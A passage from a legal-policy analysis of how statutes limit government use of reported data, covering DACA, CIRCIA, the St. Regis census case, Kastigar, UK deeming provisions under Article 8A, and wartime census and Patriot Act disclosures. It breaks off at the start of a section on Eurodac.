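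ICE may not have needed a policy change to see DACA applicants' information. Borderless Magazine's *ICE Has Access to DACA Recipients' Personal Information Despite Promises Suggesting Otherwise* (2020) described internal emails showing that ICE could already reach it in government databases. USCIS replied that its information-sharing policy had not changed since 2012. These accounts could both be true if the policy governed what USCIS handed over but not what ICE could look up itself. GAO, the congressional audit office, counted fewer than 900 cases that USCIS shared with enforcement agencies between June 2012 and June 2021, out of more than 800,000 DACA recipients. That count presumably leaves out any searches ICE ran itself.

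In August 2022, DHS wrote the restrictions into a binding rule (Ballotpedia, *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals rule (2022)*), eleven months after proposing it (Federal Register, *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals*, 2021). The rule made the restrictions harder to withdraw, but DHS evidently did not mean it to let applicants sue over a breach, since the proposal included a section headed "No Private Rights".

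Since 2025 the reprieve itself has become much weaker:

- In July 2025 a DHS spokeswoman said that DACA confers no legal status and that recipients may face arrest and deportation, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Detentions of DACA recipients show they're not shielded from Trump's mass deportations*.
- ICE arrested 261 recipients and removed 86 between 1 January and 19 November 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Noem says more than 250 DACA recipients arrested and dozens deported* (2026). DHS said that 241 of those it arrested had criminal histories, but it cited privacy and gave no details.
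- In April 2026 the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, held that having DACA is not enough by itself to end deportation proceedings, according to *Dreaming in Nightmares*, from the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group.
- Renewals that used to take about two months were taking some people as long as six, according to Axios' *Trump abandons Dreamers despite past sympathy* (2026).

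Latin Times reported that the administration had still not formally moved to end DACA by February 2026. The arrest figures do not show whether ICE found anyone through an application. But a limit on how the government uses an application is less useful to an applicant once the reprieve she applied for no longer protects her.

### What each choice costs

The main drawback of a statute is that its mistakes are slow to correct. As Singapore's law is worded, police looking for a lost child could not use contact-tracing data unless they suspected a kidnapping or another listed offence. A legislature that regrets such a restriction has to find time to amend it, whereas a minister could revise an assurance the same day.

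Legislating is usually slower than the pandemic laws suggest. Australia and Singapore passed theirs within days, in an emergency and with the public watching. A flaw in a statute about factory hoists would seldom be fixed that quickly. Some limits never become statutes. In the letter that preceded DACA's rescission in 2017, the US Attorney General wrote that Congress had repeatedly rejected legislation to do what DACA did. The government could still give an assurance without a statute, and hundreds of thousands of people relied on it when they applied.

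An agency can abandon an assurance as quickly as it can give one, and it keeps the data afterward. Warning applicants that the policy may change is honest, but it also weakens their case in court, as the DACA plaintiffs found.

A drafter can reduce both drawbacks by dividing the limit between instruments. The permitted uses, the override of other laws and the penalties belong in the statute, because people rely on them when they decide whether to report. Rules can cover forms and security, and can extend the protection to new systems, as ministers in Singapore are allowed to do. If reporting must start before the legislature can act, Australia's interim determination is a better model than a minister's speech, because it gave the app some legal protection from the day it launched.

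The case for a statute is also stronger the longer an agency keeps the data. If an agency destroys its records after 28 days, as Western Australia's Act normally required, an assurance about them has to last only that long. The address on a 2012 DACA application may still lead to the applicant's family, so an assurance about it would still have to hold after three changes of president.

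## Writing the clause: data covered, permitted uses and recipients

The protection a statute gives depends on its exact words. Two American cybersecurity laws illustrate most of the drafting choices, because Congress gave them similar clauses with a few important differences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that volunteer technical details of threats, such as the address of a malicious website. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Those reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS.

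CIRCIA's duty to report is not yet in force. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 entities (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

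### The copy in the firm's own files

A drafter first has to decide which data the limit covers. A definition can easily leave something out, as a dispute over census forms shows. In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was investigating companies that St. Regis Paper had bought. Among many other things, the FTC demanded the copies St. Regis had kept of its reports to the Census Bureau.

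St. Regis refused, and it had good reason to think the copies were safe. The Census Act forbade Commerce Department officials to use the answers for anything but statistics. The form carried a promise that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". In a 1929 proclamation, the president had told respondents not to fear disclosure. The Bureau had also supplied the spare copy and given instructions to keep it on file.

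In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered St. Regis to hand over the copies, and the company also had to pay $100 for each day it had refused. The Act's ban bound only the officials who received the reports, so it did not protect copies the company kept, and neither the form nor the proclamation could extend the Act. The Court noted that Congress had written a broader rule before, when it kept railway and motor carrier accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

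The Census Bureau thought the law protected the copies, the FTC thought it did not, and the Solicitor General, who represented the government in the case, sided with the Bureau. Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, reasoned that because the Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, a promise against those uses made sense only if it bound the rest of the government. Most respondents would probably have read the promise as Black did, but a drafter has to plan for the Court majority's reading.

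The U.S. Congress (1962) closed the gap ten months later by adding two sentences to the Census Act. No government body except the Secretary of Commerce, acting for census purposes, may require a respondent to produce a retained copy. The copies are also immune from legal process, and nobody may use them in any proceeding without the respondent's consent. Anderson and Seltzer's (2005) history of challenges to statistical confidentiality describes the change as overturning the decision, but it did so only for the copies. The Court had noted that the FTC could order St. Regis to supply the same figures from its ordinary business records, and the new sentences do not prevent that.

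CIRCIA extends the same idea to working papers. Section 681e in title 6 of the U.S. Code keeps an incident report out of evidence and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. It does the same for any record the firm created "for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting" the report.

The word "sole" narrows this protection considerably. If a hospital's security team writes one memo after an attack, both to brief the board and to fill in CISA's form, a patient who sues the hospital can probably demand it because it has two purposes. A hospital with good lawyers will write a separate memo for each purpose, but a small water company may not know to do this.

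Unlike section 28 of Britain's 1974 Act, CIRCIA gives voluntary reports the same protection as compulsory ones, under section 681c of the U.S. Code.

### The permitted uses

Both American laws have closed lists, allowing federal agencies to use the information "solely" for the purposes named. The table compares the main purposes and gives each law's rule on regulators.

| Use | 2015 Act | CIRCIA |
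|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Any cybersecurity purpose, and identifying threats and vulnerabilities | The same |
| Danger to people or the economy | Preventing or responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism | The same |
| Danger to children | Preventing, investigating or prosecuting a serious threat to a minor | The same |
| Other crimes | Offences arising from the specific threats above, and listed offences of fraud, identity theft, espionage and trade secret theft | Offences arising from the reported incident, and the 2015 Act's listed offences |
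| Regulating a firm | No, if the firm's activities are lawful or follow mandatory standards | No, if the information came solely from the report, with an exception for some regulators |
| Writing cybersecurity regulations | Yes | Yes |

Only the first and last rows are purely about cyber defence. A threat of death or economic harm, or a threat to a child, need not involve a computer.

Suppose a hospital reports a cyberattack, and the files it sends to CISA contain evidence against three employees. One is stealing patients' identities, another has threatened to kill a colleague, and a third is billing insurers for treatment that never took place. Investigators could use the files to pursue the identity theft and the death threat, but probably not the false billing, because the fraud offences on the list concern identity documents, payment cards and computers. Health care fraud is in another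 part of the criminal code.

CIRCIA also does not specify whose offence may be prosecuted. An offence "arising out of a cyber incident" will usually be the attacker's, but the wording could cover an executive who lied to investigators about the attack.

In *The Politics of Privacy in the Criminal Justice System* (2013), the legal scholar Erin Murphy surveyed federal privacy statutes and found that exemptions for law enforcement were a standard feature. Some are much wider than CIRCIA's. An older law protects information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure, but under the U.S. Code, state and local governments that receive it may use it to investigate or prosecute a criminal act, and the law does not list which offences qualify.

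A legislature will rarely tell the police to ignore a death threat, so if a drafter allows no exceptions, others will probably add one later, with less care. Some exceptions discourage reporting more than others. A company that has been attacked generally wants the police to catch the attacker, so it loses nothing if they use its report to do so. It has much more to lose if they can use the report against the company or its staff. A drafter can therefore let the police use reports fairly freely to prosecute outsiders, but allow their use against the reporting company and its employees only for a short list of grave offences.

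### Regulators that accept the same report

The 2015 Act forbids governments from using shared information to regulate a firm's "lawful activities". This protects firms less than they might hope, since a regulator usually brings an enforcement action because it thinks the firm has broken the law.

CIRCIA bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information about an incident to regulate the reporting firm or take enforcement action against it, if the information came solely from a report made directly to CISA. The bar applies whether or not the firm's activity was lawful. If a bank's report reveals that it ignored a known software flaw for months, the banking regulator cannot fine the bank based on that report.

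The bar has an exception for any regulator that expressly lets firms satisfy its reporting rule by filing with CISA. This is sensible because the regulator could already demand its own report and act on what it learned. If accepting the CISA filing meant giving up that power, few regulators would accept it, and firms would have to report the same attack twice.

As worded, the exception depends on what the regulator allows, regardless of what the firm chose. A banking regulator could announce that it accepts CISA reports and so gain the power to act on reports from banks that would rather have filed separately. A better clause would apply the exception only when the firm marks its report as serving both purposes, and only to facts that the regulator's own rule requires. CIRCIA's evidentiary bar softens the effect because it also covers proceedings before regulators, so the regulator may act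 on what it has read but must prove its case with other documents.

Both laws also let regulators draw on reports when writing cybersecurity regulations. A firm's account of its failure may therefore lead to stricter rules for its whole industry. This use is hard to object to, since the main reason to collect reports is to prevent further incidents.

### Leads

A regulator that reads a report and then asks for the server logs makes derivative use of the report. American and European courts have taken quite different views of how far a ban on use should prevent this.

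In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses refused to testify before a grand jury even though they had immunity. Prosecutors could still charge them later, but could not use their testimony or anything derived from it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this immunity was enough to compel them to testify, but that if the government later prosecutes such a witness, it must prove that its evidence comes from a source wholly independent of the testimony. Justice Marshall dissented, partly because only the prosecutors would know how they had found their evidence.

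The European Court of Justice was more lenient towards the authorities in Case C-67/91 (1992). Banks had given information to the European Commission for its competition work, and Spain's competition authority wanted to use it in a case of its own. The Court held that national authorities could not use the information as evidence. But they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia", so they could treat what they had read as a reason to open an investigation and then gather their own proof.

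The two rules would produce different results for the factory hoist. Under the European rule, an inspector who reads the firm's near-miss report can visit the factory the next morning, find the fault and start a case. Under the *Kastigar* rule, the prosecutor would have to show that the agency would have found the fault anyway, perhaps by producing an inspection schedule that predates the report. The agency would also need to keep its investigators away from the reports, or at least record what they knew before they read one. Otherwise, it could lose a good case against a dangerous firm.

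*Kastigar* rests on the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which American companies do not have. A company gets similar protection only from a statute, and CIRCIA doesn't clearly provide it. CIRCIA's evidentiary bar doesn't cover the server logs, because the firm did not create them for the report. Its bar on regulatory use covers information that came "solely" from the report, and a regulator could argue that it got the facts from the logs. The law on volunteered critical infrastructure information more explicitly preserves the power of governments and others to obtain the same information in other ways and to use it in any lawful manner.

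The *Kastigar* rule is probably worth its cost for voluntary near-miss reports, while the simpler European rule is enough for serious accidents.

### Models trained on protected reports

A model trained on protected reports makes leads much harder to trace. Suppose CISA trains a model on several thousand incident reports to score firms by how likely attackers are to breach them next. The training counts as a cybersecurity purpose, so CIRCIA allows it. A banking regulator then asks for the scores to help decide which banks to inspect.

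One bank with a bad score has never reported an incident. The model learned to recognise vulnerable banks from other banks' protected reports, but CIRCIA's bar on regulatory use may not cover this bank's score, because the score is not obviously "information about a covered cyber incident". The banks that reported told CISA about their weaknesses on the understanding that regulators would not use the information against them, and the model could now expose the same weaknesses across the industry.

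Section 681e does not mention models or scores. The 2015 Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

*Kastigar*'s test would also be difficult to apply to a model, because each score depends on thousands of reports. The nearest equivalent would be to retrain the model without a particular bank's reports and see whether that bank's score changes. This might be practical for a small statistical model but could be expensive for a large one, and it would not show how everyone else's reports affected the score. To prove that a score was independent of all the protected data, the agency would need a second model trained only on other sources.

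The clause can avoid most of this by defining the covered data to include any score, prediction or model derived from it. The list of permitted uses then applies to the model as well as the reports. Published statistics need an exemption, provided nobody can identify a firm from them, because otherwise the agency could not even announce how many attacks took place last year. The drafter should also decide what happens to the model when the agency deletes the reports, because the model will still work without them.

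### Whether the limit travels with the data

The 2015 Act, under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, requires DHS to automatically forward the threat details it receives through its real-time system to all the appropriate federal agencies. Controls may delay this forwarding only if the heads of those agencies agree unanimously.

The permitted-use list still applies when the data is shared. It binds every federal agency, official and agent, much as the US tax code binds many of the bodies that receive tax returns. State, tribal and local governments may use the information for cyber defence and for the list's crime and safety purposes, but not to regulate lawful activities. The government must be able to audit how officials use the information and must have sanctions for those who knowingly misuse it. A private company that receives threat information must respect any lawful restriction the sender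 attached.

CIRCIA requires CISA to anonymise the victim before sharing information from a compulsory report outside government, whether with infrastructure operators or the public. Operators lose little, because they mostly need to know how the attack worked. But readers may still identify the victim if the attack was unusual, or if everyone in the industry already knows, for example, which pipeline company shut down that week.

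CISA can also receive cyber incident reports through other agencies, which must pass them on within 24 hours of receiving them. CISA must then meet any stricter duty to protect a report that applied to the agency that sent it. The duty to pass reports on begins when the final rule takes effect, according to a summary of section 681g of the U.S. Code.

CIRCIA's bar on regulatory use covers only reports made directly to CISA. But a firm may be able to skip its report to CISA if it reports to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, as the National Law Review explains. A bank that uses this exception to avoid filing twice may therefore lose this protection, and its regulator could act on a report that it could not have used if the bank had sent it to CISA. A drafter can prevent this by attaching the limit to the facts in the report, whichever agency receives them first.

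### One entry point in Europe

The European Union is considering a single channel for almost all such reports, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would file through one platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the platform would pass each report to the right authorities. It would cover incidents that companies must report under the GDPR and under EU laws on network security, financial firms' digital resilience, electronic identification and critical entities, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*.

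This would save companies a lot of work, but the recipients want the information for different reasons. A national cyber response team wants to stop the attack, while a data protection authority may want to fine the company for letting it happen. If both receive the same text, the company will write it with the fine in mind, and the response team will get a more guarded account. The platform could reduce this by sending each authority only the fields its own law entitles it to demand. The technical description of the attack would then go to the response team alone.

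According to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026), ENISA would also work with Europol, the EU's police agency, and national response teams to help companies recover from ransomware. The final text should therefore state whether the police may see what a company files, and how they may use it.

Italy, France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden opposed the central platform in a joint paper, according to Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa*. They argued that it would add a layer to national systems that already work, and that most of the companies concerned do little cross-border business. They also feared that storing vulnerabilities from all 27 member states in one place would create an attractive target. A use restriction cannot address that risk, because it limits what officials may do with the data but does not prevent theft.

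The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The single entry point becomes law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

### When the protection itself expires

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. It has since let the Act lapse twice and renewed it for only months at a time.

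| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| A few days to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed during a partial shutdown |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

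Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) give the dates of the lapses. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

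Section 1510 of the U.S. Code keeps the Act's provisions in effect for anything the government obtained under it before the expiry date, so information that companies had already shared stayed protected after the lapse. Without that clause, officials could have waited until 1 October 2025 and then used ten years of data for any purpose that other laws allowed. Any statute with an expiry date needs a similar clause.

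Companies that shared information during a lapse were in a weaker position. Wiley Rein describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. The wording supports this, because Congress only replaced the expiry date, and the Act now reads as though it had been in force without a break since 2015. But a company's lawyer in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would do this, and had to decide whether to share threat information under whatever protection other laws gave.

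It is unclear how much the first lapse reduced sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the practical effect appeared limited, but gives no figures. One possible reason is that the government's automated programme mainly distributes information from its own agencies, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The lapse was also short, and many companies may have expected Congress to renew the Act. A longer lapse could do more harm. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, depends on the Act's protections, though they were lobbying for renewal.

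The lapses also create uncertainty about CIRCIA's permitted-use list. The list has no expiry date of its own, but it identifies the fraud, espionage and trade secret offences by reference to the list in the 2015 Act. If that Act expires permanently, a defendant could argue that the cross-reference no longer has any effect. A court might well reject the argument and read CIRCIA as having adopted the list as it stood in 2022. Congress could have avoided the question by naming the offences in CIRCIA itself.

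## Deeming provisions and later statutes that widen a limit

A legislature can later loosen a carefully written use limit. It can expressly add a new use or recipient, or it can leave the limit's wording unchanged and pass a deeming provision, which requires something to be treated as true for legal purposes whether or not it is.

If a statute treats a notice as delivered two days after posting, a court does not need to ask when or whether it arrived. Deeming provisions in data law work the same way. Whether a tax office's use of accident reports is compatible with the purpose of preventing accidents is ordinarily a question of fact and judgement, but no one has to decide it once a statute treats that use as compatible.

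### Three forms of deeming

Some provisions treat a new use of data as compatible with the original purpose. Section 71 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A to the UK GDPR, which says that using personal data for certain new purposes "is to be treated as processing in a manner compatible with the original purpose".

Other provisions treat some data as outside the protected class. The US statute on education statistics, as it stood before October 2001 in U.S. Congress' *Title 20*, protected the confidentiality of people in the government's surveys, but added that the section "shall not be construed to protect the confidentiality of information about institutions" that receive grants or have contracts. Similarly, under the US tax code, a taxpayer's identity is not "taxpayer return information" for some purposes. These provisions are easy to miss because they leave the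 list of permitted uses unchanged and reduce the data it applies to.

A third kind of provision allows any use that some other law authorises. Australian Privacy Principle 6.2(b) lets an organisation use or disclose personal information for a new purpose if an Australian law, or a court or tribunal order, requires or authorises it. Section 8(2)(b) of Canada's Privacy Act lets federal institutions disclose personal information for any purpose in accordance with an Act of Parliament, or a regulation under one, that authorises the disclosure. Neither rule requires anyone to compare the new purpose with the old one. Every later statute that gives an agency power to obtain information therefore widens what the privacy law allows without amending it. This is why Australia's COVIDSafe law needed its override clause.

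### The test that deeming replaces

The EU's GDPR leaves most new uses to a compatibility test. Article 6(4) tells the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, to consider five factors among others:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns health, criminal convictions or other sensitive matters
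- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The controller can skip this test if the people concerned consent or if a law authorises the new use. That law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the public interests listed in the GDPR, such as public security or the prosecution of crime. The Australian and Canadian provisions set no such requirement for laws that authorise reuse.

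Article 5(1)(b) provides that further use of data for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with the safeguards in Article 89(1), shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. The safeguards include using no more data than the research needs. This mild deeming provision resembles the German Constitutional Court's decision to relax purpose limitation for census statistics.

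### Article 8A and its annex

The UK deleted Article 6(4) from its version of the GDPR and moved the five factors, slightly reworded, into Article 8A. It also listed the cases in which a controller need not apply them: fresh consent, research and statistics with safeguards, checks on whether the controller is complying with data protection principles, uses that are authorised by law and necessary for certain public interests, and uses that meet a condition in a new Annex 2.

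Most of the remaining data protection provisions of the 2025 Act, including the schedule that contains the annex, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*. Its conditions, as ICO's *Schedules* (2025) lists them, cover:

- answering a request from a body that needs the data for a public task
- giving data to a public-interest archive
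- public security
- emergencies
- detecting, investigating, preventing or prosecuting crime
- protecting someone's vital interests
- safeguarding vulnerable people
- assessing or collecting tax
- complying with a legal obligation.

According to the official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), a use that meets one of these conditions does not need authorisation under any other law. A public authority performing its tasks cannot rely on the condition about answering requests, but the notes don't restrict the conditions for crime and tax in this way. The condition for legal obligations also adopts part of the Australian and Canadian approach, because any statute that requires a disclosure makes that disclosure compatible.

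Article 8A is stricter about data that people supplied by consent. A controller can rely on the annex to reuse such data only if it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent again, and it cannot rely on the research exception at all. People whose data an agency collected under a legal duty don't get this added protection, because nobody asked for their consent, even though they had the least choice about supplying the data.

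Section 71 also changed the purpose that a new use must be compatible with. It is now the purpose for which the controller itself collected the data, "whether from the data subject or otherwise". If a welfare ministry obtains a file from a health agency, the ministry's reason for obtaining it would appear to become the original purpose against which its later uses are judged. The health agency still has to justify handing the file over, but the purpose that patients were told about may play no part in the ministry's later decisions.

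### One new use under both rules

Suppose a safety agency holds 5,000 reports of workplace injuries, each naming the worker and the employer and describing the injury. The tax authority wants to match the names against payroll records to find workers whose employers pay them in undeclared cash. The table applies the five factors to this request.

| Factor | What the agency would consider | Effect |
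|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Preventing injuries has little to do with collecting tax | Against |
| Context | The law required the employer to report, and the worker had no say | Against |
| Nature of the data | An injury is health information, though the tax authority does not need it | Against, unless the agency removes it |
| Consequences | Workers may face tax bills, and some may hide their next injury | Against |
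| Safeguards | The agency could send only names and employers | In favour |

An official who took the factors seriously would probably refuse, but another might approve because Article 8A does not specify how much weight to give each factor.

Under the annex, the agency only needs to know whether the matching is for the assessment or collection of tax. Because it is, the use counts as compatible and the agency does not have to consider the five factors. The official notes describe every other condition as requiring that the use be "necessary", but omit that word for tax.

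The agency would still need a lawful basis for sharing the names, because under the 2025 Act compatibility alone does not make a use lawful. If it also sent the descriptions of injuries, the special rules on health data would apply. Any secrecy clause in the reporting statute would apply too, but if that clause were section 28 of the 1974 safety Act, it would be unlikely to prevent the sharing, since it allows transfers to government departments. A deeming provision in a general privacy law therefore weakens purpose limitation most where the reporting statute has no closed list of its own.

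### Is the certainty worth it?

The main argument for the annex is that people who need to share data urgently often don't, because they are afraid of breaking the law. If a landlord who holds a tenant's details for repairs comes to believe that a child in the flat is in danger, the landlord should not have to weigh five factors before calling social services. RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* says the conditions give businesses more legal certainty, but it also predicts closer scrutiny of function creep. Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined* describes the ICO's March 2026 guidance as a move away from minimising data use to avoid risk.

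The compatibility test also offers less protection than it appears to, because the organisation that wants to reuse the data applies the test, and the people concerned may never find out. Parliament at least debated the annex, and anyone can read it.

The annex mostly does little harm for emergencies, threats to life and the safeguarding of children, because the factors would nearly always have given the same answer. But for crime, tax and legal obligations, the factors would often have given the opposite answer, as they do for the injury reports. The crime condition has no threshold of seriousness, so it covers minor offences as well as murder. Singapore's contact-tracing law, by contrast, limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence.

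Parliament also has weak control over what enters the annex later. A minister can add a use by regulations if the minister "considers" it necessary for a listed public interest. These interests range from public security to regulatory inspections and the enforcement of civil claims. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations, but they normally cannot amend them and very rarely reject them. Ministers can also vary entries that Parliament wrote, but they can delete only entries that earlier regulations added. The list is therefore much more likely to grow than to shrink. Singapore's rule, under which only a new Act could widen police access, is better for people who have to report.

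### The EU's proposal on research

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would strengthen the GDPR's deeming provision for research, statistics and archiving. Article 5(1)(b) now provides that such uses are not to be considered incompatible with the original purpose, while the proposal would declare them compatible without any need for the Article 6(4) test (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The change would remove the room that the current wording arguably leaves to ask whether a particular study fits the original purpose.

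Without the test, whether data could be reused would depend almost entirely on how research is defined. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's definition blurred the line between public-interest research and commercial exploitation of data, and could cover large-scale AI development. According to Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws*, the EU's data protection authorities supported a single definition but wanted it to require systematic methods, independence and verifiable results. The UK has already chosen a broad definition. Its *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial.

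The Council's first compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) removed the Commission's definition, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. But the text still included a recital that made the Article 6(4) test unnecessary for research. A later presidency draft from the Council brought back a definition, one that requires independence, a contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. It also restored the reference to Article 6(4), to make clear that research needs no additional compatibility test.

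Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, the existing Article 5(1)(b) applies.

### Census data in wartime

When a later statute expressly widens a use limit, the change is easier to see than one made through a deeming provision, but it can happen very quickly and can cover data that people have already handed over. American census law during the Second World War is the best-documented example.

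In 1929 Congress gave individuals' census returns the confidentiality that businesses' returns already had. During the First World War, officials had used answers to the 1910 census to prosecute men who failed to register for the draft. The 1929 law allowed only statistical uses and provided that the government could "in no case" use the information to the detriment of the person it concerned.

Efforts to change the law began before the United States entered the war. Anderson and Seltzer recount in *Discussion* that in late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies proposed opening individual census records to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and military intelligence. Census Bureau director William Lane Austin led the opposition. The administration dropped the idea in early 1940 because it would have discouraged people from answering that year's census and was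 unwise in an election year.

The administration forced Austin to retire in 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, began working on a similar bill within days of his appointment. The bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December, Capt tried and failed to get an executive order bypassing the law. The Bureau of the Budget refused to put the change into the administration's draft of a war powers bill, so Capt had it sent to the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment. A newspaper reported at the time that agencies wanted the data to find Japanese people who had evaded evacuation from coastal areas.

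The change became section 1402 of the U.S. Congress' *Second War Powers Act* (1942), which the president signed on 27 March. It let the Secretary of Commerce give any record "now or hereafter" held by the Department of Commerce to any federal agency whose head requested it in writing for use "in connection with the conduct of the war". This power applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so people who had answered the 1940 census under the 1929 law lost that law's protection two years later.

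Officials used section 1402 often. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, count at least 31 requests from three agencies in the first 96 days after the president issued rules for such requests. The disclosures of business data they traced were mostly for war planning and buying supplies, and companies seem to have accepted them.

At least one request was for a list of people. In August 1943, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Secret Service asked for the names of all Japanese Americans in Washington for an investigation of reported threats against the president, and it received 79. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, Anderson and Seltzer found the correspondence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk because the Census Bureau had no record of it.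 The disclosure was legal at the time, since the phrase "in connection with the conduct of the war" was evidently broad enough to cover a Secret Service inquiry.

The Census Bureau had also supplied tables showing how many people of Japanese ancestry lived on each block, and officials used them to target Japanese Americans for removal from their homes. This larger harm did not depend on section 1402. The tables named nobody, so the ordinary confidentiality rule did not prevent their release. Anderson and Seltzer argue that small-area statistics need their own category, because officials can use them to find a vulnerable group without any individual's record. A drafter who exempts anonymous statistics from a use limit should check how small the areas are.

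It is still unclear how many names the Bureau gave out. The president's order required agencies to send a copy of each request to a statistical office in the Bureau of the Budget, but only if the information was "of a statistical character", so a request for names to investigate could escape outside review. Anderson and Seltzer found the surviving records very uneven. Charles Louis Kincannon, a former director of the Census Bureau, accused them in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009) of confusing disorganised archives with a conspiracy.

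The emergency argument for opening the records now looks weak. Even at the time, the FBI's director argued that nobody had made the security case for mass evacuation, and a federal commission later found that military necessity had not justified the removals.

Congress repealed section 1402 in March 1947, but the Federal Reports Act, which it had passed in December 1942, was not limited to the war and stayed in force. That Act let one agency pass confidential reports to another if the second could have demanded the same information itself under threat of criminal penalties. The Act's confidentiality rules still applied to the data after the transfer, but regulators and the Justice Department kept using the Act to seek business data, and the conflict continued until the *St. Regis* case.

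### Education statistics after 2001

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, collects data about students and schools. Until 2001 its statute allowed only statistical uses, and no court could admit its records on a person as evidence without that person's consent.

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the permitted uses of National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) records through section 508 of the Patriot Act. The section lets the Attorney General apply for a court order to obtain the records, including identifiable ones, to investigate or prosecute terrorism and certain related offences. Prosecutors can use the records as evidence at trial.

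The section requires a court order, but the government applies for it without anyone else being heard and only has to certify that specific facts give reason to believe the records are relevant. If the application contains that certification, the court "shall issue" the order. The section does not require the judge to examine the underlying facts. In effect, the certification establishes relevance, much as a deeming provision would.

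Seltzer and Anderson, in *NCES and the Patriot Act*, traced how the change became law:

| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September | Officials are already discussing changes to NCES confidentiality |
| 20 September | The Justice Department sends Congress a draft bill that includes one |
| 2 October | The House version of the bill appears without it |
| 11 October | The Senate version includes it |
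| 12 October | The House adopts the Senate text |
| 26 October | The president signs the Act |

NCES was slow to tell the people affected. In March 2002 Seltzer and Anderson reported that NCES surveys were still going through official approval with out-of-date confidentiality promises. The agency's website did not mention section 508 until 12 April, more than five months after it became law. A health statistics agency that ran a survey jointly with NCES had already insisted on a new warning to respondents by January.

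Nobody has established who asked for the change. In *Education statistics agency plays loose with privacy* (Route Fifty, 2002), the privacy consultant Robert Gellman blamed NCES, but NCES told Seltzer and Anderson that law enforcement agencies had developed the provision. Gellman also argued that the police had other ways to get school records, and that it would be reasonable for schools to stop supplying data.

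NCES had received no requests under section 508 by late June 2002. The change may have been harmless or unnecessary, but eight months is too short a period to be sure.

Congress kept the Attorney General's power to obtain this data when it rewrote the education statistics law in 2002. NCES's *Confidentiality Laws* says confidentiality is protected "in all instances" because the Attorney General must protect any data obtained. That may be true of limits on disclosure, but it is misleading about limits on use, because a student's answers may become evidence against the student.

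### Eurodac

The EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, Eurodac, grew much more slowly. The EU created it in 2000 to help determine which country was responsible for an asylum claim. If someone fingerprinted in Greece later applied for asylum in Germany, the database would show that Greece had already taken their fingerprints.

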